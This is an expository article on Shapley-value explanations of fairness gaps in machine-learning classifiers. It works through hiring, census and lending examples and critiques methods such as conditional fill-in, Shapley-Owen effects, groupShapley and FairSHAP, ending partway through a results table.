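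Suppose 400 hiring applicants with A = 1 and 40 with A = 0 are suitable, and all of them belong to the club. The employer invites every suitable applicant, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. The demographic parity gap is still 0.8, but the gap in true positive rates is zero. When that zero gap is divided, marginal fill-in gives A and B shares of zero. Conditional fill-in from all applicants gives A +0.4 and B −0.4, because knowing only A gives an expected gap of 0.8, which disappears once B is also known. If the analyst fills in values only from suitable applicants, all of whom are members, both shares are zero. The choice of background data can therefore give features large, opposite shares even when the total gap is zero.

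Begley and colleagues also cover conditional demographic parity, which compares people who are alike on "resolving" features, meaning features on which a decision-maker may legitimately discriminate. If club membership is a resolving feature, the auditor compares members with members and non-members with non-members. The employer invites all members and no non-members, so the gap is zero in both comparisons. The auditor's judgement about whether membership is an acceptable reason for an invitation now determines both the total gap and how it is divided.

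According to Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, Guilherme Pelegrina and Sajid Siraj's 2024 method divides a classifier's true positive or false positive rate among its features. In a second 2024 paper, Pelegrina and Siraj, with Leonardo Duarte and Michel Grabisch, extended the method to unfairness. An analyst can, for example, compute the difference between men's and women's true positive rates and then measure each feature's contribution to it.

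Group differences in SHAP values usually concern scores or predicted probabilities, whereas error rates concern decisions, which depend on the cut-off. The second paper's title describes the approach as "threshold-dependent". In the example with scores of ±1 and ±2, the gap in average scores is zero. The gap in invitation rates is 50 percentage points with a cut-off of 1.5 and zero with a cut-off of 0.5, which half of each group exceeds. When the target is the decision at the 1.5 cut-off, conditional fill-in attributes half of the 50 points to group membership, but it attributed nothing to group membership when the target was the score.

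### Equal attributions and equal outcomes

Mougan and colleagues compare whole distributions of attributions instead of dividing a gap. They say a model achieves equal treatment if its attributions are statistically independent of group membership. They use the test from Ferrara's thesis described earlier, in which a second model predicts people's groups from their attributions, and they call that second model the inspector.

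The measure of the inspector's success is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, counting ties as half. If attributions are independent of group membership, every inspector has an AUC of 0.5, so an AUC significantly above 0.5 is evidence of unequal treatment. In the hiring example with marginal fill-in, an applicant with A = 1 gets a higher attribution to B than an applicant with A = 0 in 81% of pairs, and the two tie in 18%, so the AUC is 0.90.

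The test can be run without the actual outcomes, which are needed to calculate an error-rate gap. Mougan Navarro (2025) uses it in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* to monitor deployed models before their predictions affect anyone, when nobody yet knows which predictions are correct.

Equal treatment in this strict sense implies demographic parity. A prediction is the baseline plus the sum of the person's attributions, so if the attributions have the same joint distribution in both groups, the predictions also have the same distribution. Any cut-off then selects the same proportion of each group.

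Weaker comparisons of attributions don't have this property. Suppose an employer gives applicants two tests, each scored +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail, and invites those whose total is 2. In one group, half of the applicants pass both tests and half fail both. In the other, half pass only the first test and half pass only the second. With the total score as the target and marginal fill-in, a test's attribution equals its score, so it is +1 for half of each group and −1 for the other half. Each test's attributions therefore have the same distribution, and the same average, in both groups. But the employer invites half of the first group and nobody from the second.

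An auditor would have to look at the two attributions together to notice the difference, and even the inspector might fail to detect it. The experiments that Ferrara reprints in his thesis use logistic regression as the inspector, which adds up a weighted effect of each attribution. No weights separate these two groups on average, so logistic regression would do no better than chance, although a more flexible inspector could identify every applicant's group.

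The inspector also omits the protected attribute's own attribution, so it has nothing to inspect for the lender whose only feature is sex and who approves every man and no woman. If a model uses the protected attribute, an auditor needs to check that attribution separately.

Demographic parity also does not imply equal attributions. In another example from Mougan and colleagues, a model adds two features whose distributions are swapped between two groups. The first feature averages −2 and the second +2 in one group, and the reverse holds in the other. The totals have the same distribution in both groups, so every cut-off satisfies demographic parity. Yet the attributions differ between the groups, and dividing the gap of zero gives one feature −4 and the other +4.

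Ferrara interprets such cases as bias for a group on one feature that hides bias against it on another, and says that members of the two groups face different decision logic. This description is doubtful for the example, where the model applies one formula to everyone and gives both features the same weight. The groups have different strengths, which contribute equally to their scores in total. The test detects a real difference in how people earn their scores, but whether that is unequal treatment depends on whether the weights are justified.

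Experiments in Ferrara's thesis show that the test can at least avoid flagging group differences that a model doesn't use. The researchers simulated 10,000 records with three features and varied how strongly one of them correlated with group membership. The inspector's AUC rose with the correlation when the outcome depended on all three features, but stayed near 0.5 when the outcome depended only on the other two. In the second case, inspectors that used the raw features falsely indicated that the model was unfair.

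They also compared pairs of racial groups in US census data on income. An inspector working from attributions had a higher AUC than one working from predictions alone. Education was a strong proxy, while weekly hours mattered less. A list of attributions contains more information than their sum, so it should usually help an inspector guess a person's group, and the higher AUC is therefore not by itself evidence of hidden discrimination.

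### Groups first, features second

*Shapley meets Rawls*, by Amri-Jouidel and colleagues, uses two games. In the first, the players are groups, and the worth of a coalition of groups is a rate, such as the selection rate or true positive rate, among all their members. The researchers divide this by the rate a random classifier would have, and set the worth of the empty coalition to zero. For two groups, the Shapley values are

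φ₁ = ½ [v(1,2) + v(1) − v(2)]

φ₂ = ½ [v(1,2) + v(2) − v(1)]

Subtracting gives φ₁ − φ₂ = v(1) − v(2), so the groups have equal Shapley values exactly when they have equal rates. Demographic parity is therefore equivalent to equal group shares of the selection rate. Equalised odds requires equal shares of both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Sufficiency, which is stricter than predictive parity, requires equal shares of both the rate at which positive predictions are correct and the rate at which negative predictions are wrong.

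These equivalences are correct, but with two groups they only restate the subtraction of one group's rate from the other's. The shares are harder to interpret than the rates. In the hiring example, the selection rates are 0.9 for A = 1, 0.1 for A = 0 and 0.5 overall. Dividing by a random classifier's rate of 0.5 gives worths of 1.8, 0.2 and 1. The group shares are then 1.3 and −0.3, although no group can have a negative selection rate. The negative share arises because the rate for both groups together is an average of their separate rates, not a sum. The difference between the shares is 1.6, which is the gap of 0.8 divided by 0.5.

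In the second game, the players are features, and the total to be divided is one group's share from the first game. Each feature's contribution to the gap is the difference between its shares for the two groups. The researchers obtain the worth of a set of features by training a classifier on those features alone. This is a version of the old approach of training a new model for every subset, rather than marginal or conditional fill-in.

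Retraining can change how the gap is divided. Suppose an analyst applies the method to the hiring example with A and B as features, and trains the classifiers to reproduce the employer's invitations. A classifier trained only on A would invite everyone with A = 1 and nobody else, so its gap would be 1. With B alone, or with both features, the gap is 0.8. A adds 1 to the gap if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its share is 0.5, and B gets the remaining 0.3. More than half of the gap is attributed to A, the protected attribute, partly because the classifier trained only on A, which the employer doesn't use, would discriminate more than the one the employer does use.

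For the second stage, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also prove that a fairness criterion holds for the classifiers trained on every possible subset of features if and only if every feature contributes equally to the two groups' shares in the games restricted to each subset. Parity for the full classifier alone does not guarantee equal contributions, because one feature can widen the gap by as much as another narrows it.

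With more groups, the first stage gives more information than a simple subtraction. The method can also add a stage for each additional protected attribute. These stages help detect what Michael Kearns and others call fairness gerrymandering, where a model looks fair for each attribute separately but not for their combinations. For example, a lender who approved only white men and Black women could still have equal approval rates by sex and by race.

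### Testing whether a contribution is real

A gap measured on a sample may be due to chance. For the first stage, Amri-Jouidel and colleagues divide the difference between the two group shares by its estimated standard error:

Z = (φ₁ − φ₂) / √[ (b² / β²) p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p is the rate for both groups combined, and β is the random classifier's rate. For the true positive rate, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of actual positives in each group. The constant b depends on the allocation rule and is 1 for the Shapley value. If the groups' underlying rates are equal, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond about ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The constants cancel, leaving the ordinary test for a difference between two proportions.

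The test for features is more useful because no standard formula covers them. A feature's contribution combines the rates of many classifiers evaluated on the same people, so their errors are correlated. The researchers derive the variance of each group's contribution and the covariance between them, then divide the difference by its standard error as before.

Their formula took about eight minutes for all five allocation rules on a machine with 56 processor cores. Bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data, took 78 to 99 minutes per rule. The two approaches mostly agreed. For education under one rule, however, the bootstrap's 95% interval was 0.020 to 0.133, which excludes zero, while the formula's was −0.025 to 0.178, which includes it.

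Both the formula and the bootstrap keep the trained classifiers fixed, so they measure the uncertainty from testing on a limited number of people, but not how much the contributions would change if the developer trained them on a different sample.

### Census results under five allocation rules

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues applied the method to the same census data that Begley and colleagues used. Their classifier combined five types of model and used only age, years of education, weekly hours and marital status. They examined true positive rates, which are the shares of men and women earning more than $50,000 whom the classifier correctly identified.

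The men's share was 1.047 and the women's was 0.565, a difference of 0.482 (95% interval 0.407 to 0.557). The test data contained 2,862 men and 501 women with high incomes. Together with the shares, these counts imply true positive rates of about 84% for men and 60% for women, a gap of about 24 percentage points. Men with high incomes were therefore about 1.4 times as likely as women with high incomes to be recognised, although the men's share was almost twice the women's (65% and 35% of the total).

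The same counts make it possible to convert the published Shapley contributions into percentage points of each group's rate:

| Feature | Men | Women | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24.1 | 2.6 | +21.5 |
| Education | 15.2 | 11.9 | +3.3 |
| Weekly hours | 13.8 | −0.2 | +14.0 |
| Marital status | 31.1 | 45.9 | −14.8 |
| Total | 84.2 | 60.2 | +24.0 |

Age and weekly hours helped the classifier recognise high-earning men but barely helped it recognise high-earning women. Marital status helped it recognise both groups, women more than men. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues say that marital status penalises men, but in these figures it raises men's true positive rate by 31 points.

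This matters because they hope the signs will guide policy. They argue that if a feature helps both groups but helps men more, reducing its influence closes the gap by making both groups worse off, whereas if it helps men and harms women, reducing its influence also benefits women. To tell these cases apart, an analyst needs the feature's contribution to each group's own rate. The group shares don't provide this directly, because each share also subtracts half of the other group's rate. Age, for example, contributes −0.006 to the women's share, although it raises their true positive rate by 2.6 points.

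The researchers repeated the analysis with four other allocation rules. Equal surplus and solidarity appeared earlier. The consensus value is the average of the Shapley and equal surplus values, and the least square prenucleolus chooses shares that make coalitions' gains and losses relative to their worths as even as possible. These are the features' contributions to the difference between the group shares:

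| Rule | Age | Education | Weekly hours | Marital status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.430 | 0.067* | 0.281 | −0.296 | 0.482 |
| Equal surplus | 0.817 | −0.152* | 0.218 | −0.402 | 0.481 |
| Solidarity | 0.131 | 0.042 | 0.087 | −0.019* | 0.241 |
| Consensus | 0.624 | −0.043* | 0.250 | −0.349 | 0.482 |
| Least square prenucleolus | 0.409 | 0.076* | 0.288 | −0.292 | 0.481 |

An asterisk marks contributions that are not significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Small differences in the totals come from rounding. The solidarity total is half as large because the solidarity rule halves the difference between two groups' shares.

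The researchers treat a feature as a source of unfairness if its contribution is significant under at least three of the five rules. Age and weekly hours are significant under all five, marital status under four and education under one. This agreement is weaker evidence than five independent tests would provide, because all the rules use the same classifiers and the same people, and the consensus value is calculated from two of the other rules. In this case the least square prenucleolus also nearly duplicates the Shapley value. The agreement supports the direction of the main effects but leaves their size uncertain, since age accounts for 0.430 of the difference under the Shapley value and 0.817 under equal surplus.

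As a check, the researchers adjusted the classifier's decisions with a standard method for equalising error rates. The difference between the group shares fell to 0.047, which was not significant, and no feature's contribution differed significantly between men and women under any rule. The gap shrank without the large opposing contributions found in Begley and colleagues' corrected network.

Marital status narrows the gap in Amri-Jouidel and colleagues' analysis, but it was a major contributor to the gap in Begley and colleagues' original network, and Pelegrina and Siraj's team also identified it as a main source of unfairness. The first two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different games. Begley and colleagues divided a gap in average predictions among 12 features, including sex and relationship, and used marginal fill-in on one network. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues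 divided a gap in true positive rates among four features and trained a new classifier for each subset. An auditor who reported only that marital status "contributes to unfairness" in the census data would not tell readers whether it widens or narrows the gap being measured.

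## What changes when features overlap or interact?

The two census analyses divided their gaps among different sets of features. Using a different set can change a feature's share even when the model, its predictions and the target stay the same.

### Adding a copy of a feature

Kumar and colleagues derive what happens when the data contain an exact copy of a feature. Suppose a model uses two features, income (A) and sex (B), where B is the protected attribute. For one person, v(∅) = 0, v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0.2 and v(A,B) = 1. Income adds 0 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, so it gets 0.4. Sex adds 0.2 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so it gets 0.6.

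Now the analyst adds a third player, form of address (C), which always matches sex. With conditional fill-in, knowing C is as good as knowing B, and knowing both is no better than knowing one:

| Coalition | ∅ | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Income still adds 0 when it joins first, but it now joins first in a third of the orders instead of half. In the rest it adds 0.8, so its share rises to 0.533. Sex adds 0.2 in the two orders where it joins first, 1 in the order where it joins after income but before form of address, and 0 whenever it joins after form of address. Its share is (0.2 + 0.2 + 1)/6 = 0.233, and form of address gets the same.

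The protected attribute's share has fallen from 0.6 to 0.233, although no prediction has changed. Adding the shares of B and C doesn't recover the original 0.6, because they sum to only 0.467. With ten identical columns for sex, income would get 0.727 and each sex column would get 0.027.

The copies' combined share can also rise. In the hiring example, the protected attribute had a conditional share of 0.2 and club membership had 0.3. Adding a copy of the protected attribute would reduce its own share to 0.133, but the two copies together would get 0.267. Their combined share rises because the protected attribute adds most when it joins first, and having two copies makes it more likely that one of them does.

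Marginal fill-in avoids the problem if the model ignores the copy, because the copy then gets zero and the other shares don't change. If the model uses both columns, their shares depend on how training happened to split the weight between them. Sarpong and Commey point out that marginal and conditional attributions can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated. For example, the model 0.99B + 0.01C makes the same predictions as B alone when C is a copy of B. For someone whose values are 1 above average, marginal fill-in gives C 0.01 and conditional fill-in gives it 0.5, which is 50 times as much. With a weight of 0.001 on C, the factor would be 500.

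Causal knowledge can help with exact copies. If sex determines the form of address, an analyst using asymmetric Shapley values can require sex to join before form of address, which then gets zero. Kumar and colleagues say that the other shares then return to their original values. With the numbers above, this is true only if form of address also joins after income. Without that second requirement, income still gets 0.533 and sex gets 0.467.

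### Shares and the effect of removing a feature

A feature's share of a fairness gap doesn't predict what will happen if a developer removes the feature, even when the share is large. In an imaginary example, two employers each have a model that promotes every man and no woman, so the demographic parity gap is 1 for both. Neither model has sex as an input.

One employer's model uses shift (B) and site (C). Men work nights and women work days at the northern site, and the reverse is true at the southern site. Each site employs equal numbers of men and women. Shift and site are each independent of sex, but together they determine it. The other employer's model uses form of address (B) and cut of uniform (C), which both always match sex.

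Suppose each employer removes B and trains a new model to reproduce the old promotions as well as possible. With conditional fill-in, the results are:

| | Shift and site | Address and uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Worth of C alone | 0 | 1 |
| Worth of B and C together | 1 | 1 |
| Share of each feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap after removing B and retraining | 0 | 1 |

Any model that uses only site must promote men and women at the same rate, because both sexes are equally common at each site. Removing shift therefore closes the gap. Removing the form of address does not change the gap, because the new model can identify every man by his uniform.

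The shares are equal because the Shapley value averages what each feature adds over both joining orders. Shift adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, while form of address adds 1 if first and 0 if second. To predict the effect of removing B, the developer needs only what B adds when it joins last, v(B,C) − v(C), which is 1 for shift and 0 for form of address. This works here because the average prediction given C is also the best prediction a retrained model could make from C. The prediction of the removal effect can fail if the original model is far from optimal.

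Marginal fill-in can be even more misleading. If the second employer's model used only the form of address, marginal fill-in would attribute the whole gap to that feature. Giving everyone the same form of address would close the gap, but retraining the model on that uniform data would reopen it.

Removal effects can't replace shares for dividing the gap, because they add up to 2 for shift and site and to 0 for form of address and uniform. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions the expectation that importance is additive when features interact. It also notes that correlation distorts both Shapley values and leave-one-out measures, which compare a model's performance with and without a feature.

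The same problem arises when analysts use Shapley values to choose features for a model. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, distinguish a feature's average contribution from whether it is redundant once all the other features are known. In their example, X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome is X₃ plus noise. The Shapley values divide up the variance in the outcome that the features explain, which is 3 if X₁ and each noise term have a variance of 1. X₁ and X₂ are redundant once X₃ is known, but they get 0.33 and 0.83, or 39% of the total, while X₃ gets 1.83. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) similarly warns that nonzero shares for irrelevant features undermine the use of Shapley values for selecting features.

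Zheng and Raskutti propose replacing the average of a feature's marginal contributions with the minimum. A minimum of 0 then identifies a redundant feature, provided that a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to larger ones. Shift violates this condition because it adds 0 by itself but 1 once site is known. Its minimum is 0, even though removing it closes the gap. Form of address and uniform also have minimums of 0. Each is redundant given the other, but dropping both would lose all the information.

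For prediction problems, Zheng and Raskutti justify the condition partly by assuming that the data contain no exact cancellations. The balance between shift and site is such a cancellation. The assumption may be reasonable when selecting features for accuracy, but an auditor looking for combinations that reveal a protected attribute shouldn't rely on it.

Redundancy also makes shares a poor match for everyday explanations. Kumar and colleagues cite an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle's wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the game is the same as in the three-party parliament described earlier, so temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. The wings would still grow long without one of the mutations, but not outside those temperatures, and Lipton argues that people prefer to cite necessary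 causes like temperature.

### The Shapley interaction index

The difference between the two employers lies in how the features combine. For two features, their interaction is the worth of both together minus what each is worth alone:

I(B,C) = v(B,C) − v(B) − v(C) + v(∅)

This gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for shift and site, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for form of address and uniform. A positive interaction means that the features are worth more together than separately, while a negative one means that they overlap or that one weakens the other's effect. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls the two main types of interaction synergistic and redundant.

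When there are other features, the interaction may depend on which of them are already present. The Shapley interaction index averages over these possibilities. For features i and j among n players,

I(i,j) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that contains neither i nor j. Similar formulas cover larger sets of features, and for a single feature the index is the ordinary Shapley value.

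Bordt and von Luxburg point out that interactions aren't visible in the shares, because the Shapley value splits each joint effect equally among the features involved. Shift has no effect of its own and gets half of a joint effect of +1, so its share is 0.5. Form of address has an effect of 1 on its own and gets half of a joint effect of −1, so its share is also 0.5. The shares therefore don't distinguish a model that relies on individual features from one that relies on combinations. A feature with no effect of its own could even get a share of zero if its interactions with two other features were +0.4 and −0.4.

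When interactions involve at most two features, the loss from removing a feature is its share plus half the sum of its interactions. For shift this is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and for form of address it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. So if an auditor reports the interaction along with the shares, a developer can distinguish the two employers. With interactions among three or more features, the pairwise indices are no longer enough.

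The index also depends on the choices that define the game, including the feature set and the fill-in rule. In the example with income and sex, their interaction is 0.8. Adding form of address as a feature reduces it to 0.4, and the index for sex and form of address is −0.6, a sign that they duplicate each other. When the hiring gap of 0.8 is the target, the protected attribute and club membership have an interaction of −0.8 with conditional fill-in and 0 with marginal fill-in.

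Opposite effects can also cancel out in a single interaction index. If we averaged the two employers' games, each feature would be worth 0.5 alone and both would be worth 1 together. The interaction would be 0, the same as for two features whose effects add.

Interactions among many features are hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard patterns, where the output depends on a combination of features but on none of them individually. They used between 100 and 1,000,000 samples to estimate the worth of each coalition. They could measure a three-way interaction precisely but only detect a seven-way one, because measuring it would have required far too many samples. With too few samples, spurious effects appeared for smaller sets of features. An auditor could therefore mistake part of a complicated interaction for an effect of the protected attribute alone.

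### Shapley-Owen effects

Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, applies the interaction index to the variance of a model's output. The worth of a coalition S is

v(S) = Var( E[f(X) | X_S] )

which measures how much the expected output varies with the features in S. It is zero for the empty coalition and equals the output's total variance for the full one. The Shapley value of a single feature in this game is its Shapley effect, and the interaction index of a set of features is the set's Shapley-Owen effect.

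For both employers, half the staff get a prediction of 1 and half get 0, so the total variance is 0.25 and each feature has a Shapley effect of 0.125. The Shapley-Owen effect is +0.25 for the pair of shift and site, and −0.25 for the pair of form of address and uniform. Divided by the total variance, these are +1 and −1, as before.

Ruess proposes first deciding which features, or sets of features, are sensitive and then setting limits on their effects. A limit can therefore apply to the combination of gender and ethnicity as well as to each separately. Ruess cites a case discussed by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, in which a court dismissed a discrimination suit by Black women because the employer had hired women, although those women were white. For the lender described earlier, who approves only white men and Black women, neither sex nor race alone explains any of the variance if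 the four groups are equally large, but together they explain all of it. Their Shapley-Owen effect is therefore the full variance, which shows that the discrimination depends on the combination.

A small effect is harder to interpret. Ruess gives an example with three independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The output equals X₂ if X₁ = 1 and X₃ otherwise. The Shapley effects are 25% of the variance for X₁ and 37.5% each for X₂ and X₃. The pair X₂ and X₃ has a Shapley-Owen effect of zero, so Ruess concludes that the decision may be called "completely unbiased" with respect to this pair.

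That conclusion is wrong. If X₂ were sex and X₃ ethnicity, the model would decide half the cases by sex and the other half by ethnicity. Knowing both features explains half of the variance. The zero means only that their effects add up without interacting. An auditor who wants to limit the pair's total influence should look at v(X₂,X₃), or treat the pair as one player.

Variance also doesn't show which group a model favours, so a model that favours men has the same Shapley effects as one that favours women to the same extent. Nearly equal Shapley effects for gender and ethnicity, another constraint that Ruess suggests, wouldn't establish fairness either, because both effects could be large. Ruess argues that Shapley-Owen effects are the only way to measure fairness if one accepts a few axioms for dividing importance. Like the original uniqueness theorem, this argument takes the value function,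 here variance, as given.

Ruess also offers a faster way to calculate the effects, which approximates the model by a sum of polynomials and includes bounds on the error. An analyst can reuse the polynomials for different sets of features. If features are correlated, the method first converts them one by one into independent variables, keeping only the part of each feature that the earlier ones don't predict. In general, this conversion changes the effects, though Ruess states that it doesn't.

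Suppose A and B are normal variables with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the model outputs B. The correct Shapley effects are 0.32 for A and 0.68 for B, and their interaction is −0.64. Converting the features to independent variables starting with B gives A 0 and B 1, while starting with A gives A 0.64 and B 0.36. The interaction becomes zero in both cases, so the calculation removes the overlap between a protected attribute and its proxy.

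### Grouping features

An analyst can avoid dividing credit between overlapping features by treating them as one player. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the usual formula to groups of features, with all members of a group joining a coalition together. In the earlier example, grouping sex with form of address restores the original game, so income gets 0.4 and the group gets 0.6, however many copies of sex the group contains.

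This differs from adding up individual shares, which gave sex and form of address only 0.467. Jullum and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. When they simulated linear models with ten features, the two methods diverged more as correlations increased. Interactions can also make the methods disagree. If an effect of 1 requires three independent features, each gets a third, so two of them sum to two-thirds, but as a group those two would get only half.

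Grouping also reduces computation: putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms in the formula by a factor of more than 10 trillion. Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by their practical meaning or by how strongly they depend on each other. They say neither is the standard choice and comparing several groupings may be informative. Pliatsika gives the example of combining systolic and diastolic blood pressure in *We need to explain our explanations*, because medical treatment usually affects both.

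Grouping is especially useful for one-hot encoding, which turns a categorical feature into several yes-or-no columns, one for each category. Sex might become a "male" column and a "female" column, each of which determines the other. If both are players, they cause the same problem as an exact copy. Marginal fill-in can also create records that place a person in two mutually exclusive racial categories or in none. Pliatsika recommends treating the encoded columns as one player, which prevents such records.

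Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, describe how confusing separate columns for one feature can be. A medical explanation could list "smoker: yes" being 0 and "smoker: no" being 1 as two reasons for a low risk of cancer. To measure the total influence of race, they add the attributions of its columns. The sum is easier to read, but it may differ from the share that race would get as a single player.

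Grouping features hides their individual contributions. In the hiring example, a group containing the protected attribute and club membership gets the whole gap of 0.8, whether the employer uses one, the other or both. Opposite effects within a group can also cancel. If sex raises a score by 10 points and income lowers it by 10, a group containing both may get zero.

Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that grouping features can hide their individual contributions. They demonstrate their method on 10,302 car insurance records, with 23 features in three groups: personal information, track record and car information. The personal group includes gender, age, marital status, income and distance to work. For a 60-year-old married doctor, this group lowered the predicted probability of a claim, but the result doesn't show whether his gender raised or lowered it. Such an explanation may suit a customer,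 but someone checking for sex discrimination would need gender as a separate player.

Merging values within a feature can also hide differences. Hwang and colleagues used 46,144 census records from Virginia to train models that predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They replaced exact ages with ranges and retrained the model each time. Age generally became more important as the number of ranges increased. For some people, using 5 or 10 ranges instead of exact ages changed age's rank among the features by up to 20 places. Where age had been a person's most important feature, it often fell three to five places.

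The researchers also reduced race to two categories, one racial group and everyone else. The average importance of race fell whichever group they singled out. When they singled out White people, the average fell only slightly, but race was the most important feature for far fewer people. Because they retrained the models, these changes reflect differences in the predictions as well as the explanations.

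Merging categories can conceal a disparity even when the predictions don't change. Suppose equal numbers of White and Black people apply to a lender that approves 70% of White applicants, 30% of Black applicants and 50% of Asian applicants. If the data combine White and Black applicants into one category, that category and the Asian category both have an approval rate of 50%. An auditor who receives only the merged data would find no gap to divide among the features.

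## Do interventions guided by Shapley values make models fairer?

A developer who knows each feature's share of a fairness gap could use the shares to guide changes such as editing the training data, dropping a feature, adding a correction to the model or reweighting training records. Researchers have tested all of these, and the gaps often shrank. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the Shapley values, because the same procedures also match people across groups, retrain the model or bring in new data.

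### How FairSHAP edits training data

Zhu, Bian and You (2026), in *FairSHAP*, use Shapley values to choose which entries in the training data to change. Their target is the amount by which a person's prediction changes when only the protected attribute A is switched:

DR(x) = |f(x̌, A = 0) − f(x̌, A = 1)|

Here x̌ stands for the person's other features. Zhu, Bian and You call this quantity discriminative risk, but "sensitivity" describes it well enough. Starting from a trained model, the method has five steps:

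1. Split the training records into two groups by protected attribute.
2. Match each person with the most similar person in the other group who has the same actual outcome.
3. Compute Shapley values for the person's sensitivity, using the match's record as a single baseline.
4. Replace every value whose attribution is at least 0.05 with the match's value.
5. Repeat with the groups' roles reversed, combine the edited records and train a new model on them.

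Suppose a woman who repaid her loan is matched with a man who repaid his. Switching the recorded sex changes her prediction by 0.12 and his by 0.02, and Shapley values divide the 0.10 difference among the features. If her part-time work accounts for 0.07 and her short credit history for 0.03, FairSHAP replaces her working hours with his and keeps her credit history. Switching the recorded sex in the edited record then changes the original model's prediction by 0.05.

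FairSHAP never edits the protected attribute, A. Sensitivity compares the model's outputs under both values of A, regardless of which value the record has, so A is a null player and gets a Shapley value of zero. FairSHAP edits the features that make the model's output depend more strongly on A. If a model ignores A, sensitivity is zero for everyone and there is nothing to edit. In the hiring example, FairSHAP would leave the data unchanged, even though the demographic parity gap is 0.8.

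Zhu, Bian and You prove a limit on the gap between two groups' average predictions. The gap can't exceed the average sensitivity in either group plus the total variation distance between the groups' other features. This distance is the largest difference between the shares of the two groups that have any given set of feature values. In the hiring example, the sensitivity is 0 and the distance is 0.8, so the limit is 0.8, which equals the actual gap. Reducing sensitivity lowers the limit but doesn't necessarily lower the gap.

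### The theorem and its leftover term

The main theorem concerns the original model's sensitivity for one edited record. If FairSHAP replaces m features with attributions φₖ, then

DR(after) = DR(before) − Σ φₖ + I ≤ DR(before) − 0.05m + I

The last term, I, is the "interaction residual", which Zhu, Bian and You define as whatever amount makes the equation true. The equation therefore rules out an increase in sensitivity only if I is no larger than 0.05m.

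The leftover arises because an attribution averages a feature's effect over many coalitions, whereas an edit changes one or more features while the rest of the record stays as it is. In the example above the effects simply add up, so I is zero. Now suppose that working hours and credit history interact:

| Working hours | Credit history | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| his | his | 0.02 |
| hers | his | 0.18 |
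| his | hers | 0.14 |
| hers | hers | 0.10 |

Her working hours contribute 0.16 when added first and −0.04 when added second, so their attribution is the average, 0.06. Her credit history gets 0.02. FairSHAP therefore replaces only her working hours, and her sensitivity rises from 0.10 to 0.14. The leftover term is 0.10, twice the maximum the theorem could allow for one edit.

A further result limits the size of the leftover:

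|I| ≤ M (½ + √m) ε²

where ε is the distance between the person and the match, and M limits how quickly the slope of the sensitivity can change between them. For this to help, the match must be close and the sensitivity must be smooth, meaning twice differentiable. The absolute value in the definition has a kink where the two predictions are equal, so Zhu, Bian and You assume either a smoothed version or a region without the kink. As matches get closer, the attributions shrink in proportion to ε and the leftover in proportion to ε², so the leftover eventually becomes negligible. But with a fixed threshold of 0.05, the attributions eventually become too small to trigger any edits as well.

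To check how close the matched pairs were, the researchers measured distances for 5,000 people in each of two datasets. On Adult, the census data described earlier, matched pairs were 1.56 apart on average and random pairs 3.98. On a larger census dataset, the averages were 1.95 and 6.32. The matches are better than chance, but 1.56 is not small on this scale, since two people who differ only in occupation are 1.41 apart. Squaring a distance above 1 also makes it larger. Without an estimate of M, we can't conclude from these figures that the leftover is small.

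The smoothness condition is a bigger problem because the main experiments use XGBoost, which builds models from many decision trees. Such a model's predictions are constant between splits and jump at them. If no split lies in the region around the person and the match, the sensitivity is constant there, so every attribution is zero and FairSHAP makes no edit. If a split there changes the sensitivity, the condition fails. The limit on I therefore never covers an edit that FairSHAP makes to data for an XGBoost model.

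Even a perfect bound would describe only how the old model responds to an edited record, but fairness depends on how the new model treats unedited people. Attributions can change considerably from one model to the other. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares SHAP feature rankings before and after bias mitigation. On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, the rank correlation was 0.95 for logistic regression but only 0.67 for a neural network. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether FairSHAP works.

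### Results on five datasets

Zhu, Bian and You tested FairSHAP on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit (1,000 loan applicants), the larger census dataset and a set of credit card clients. With both sex and race as protected attributes on Adult and COMPAS, this made seven tests. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains a model on four-fifths of the data, tests it on the rest and repeats this until every fifth has served as the test set. These are the averages and standard deviations over the five folds for two of the tests:

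| Data | Measure | Original model | After FairSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Sensitivity | 0.0315 ± 0.0037 | 0.0273 ± 0.0047 |
| | Demographic parity gap | 0.1805 ± 0.0066 | 0.1558 ± 0.0130 |
| | True positive rate gap | 0.0735 ± 0.0275 | 0.0393 ± 0.0254 |
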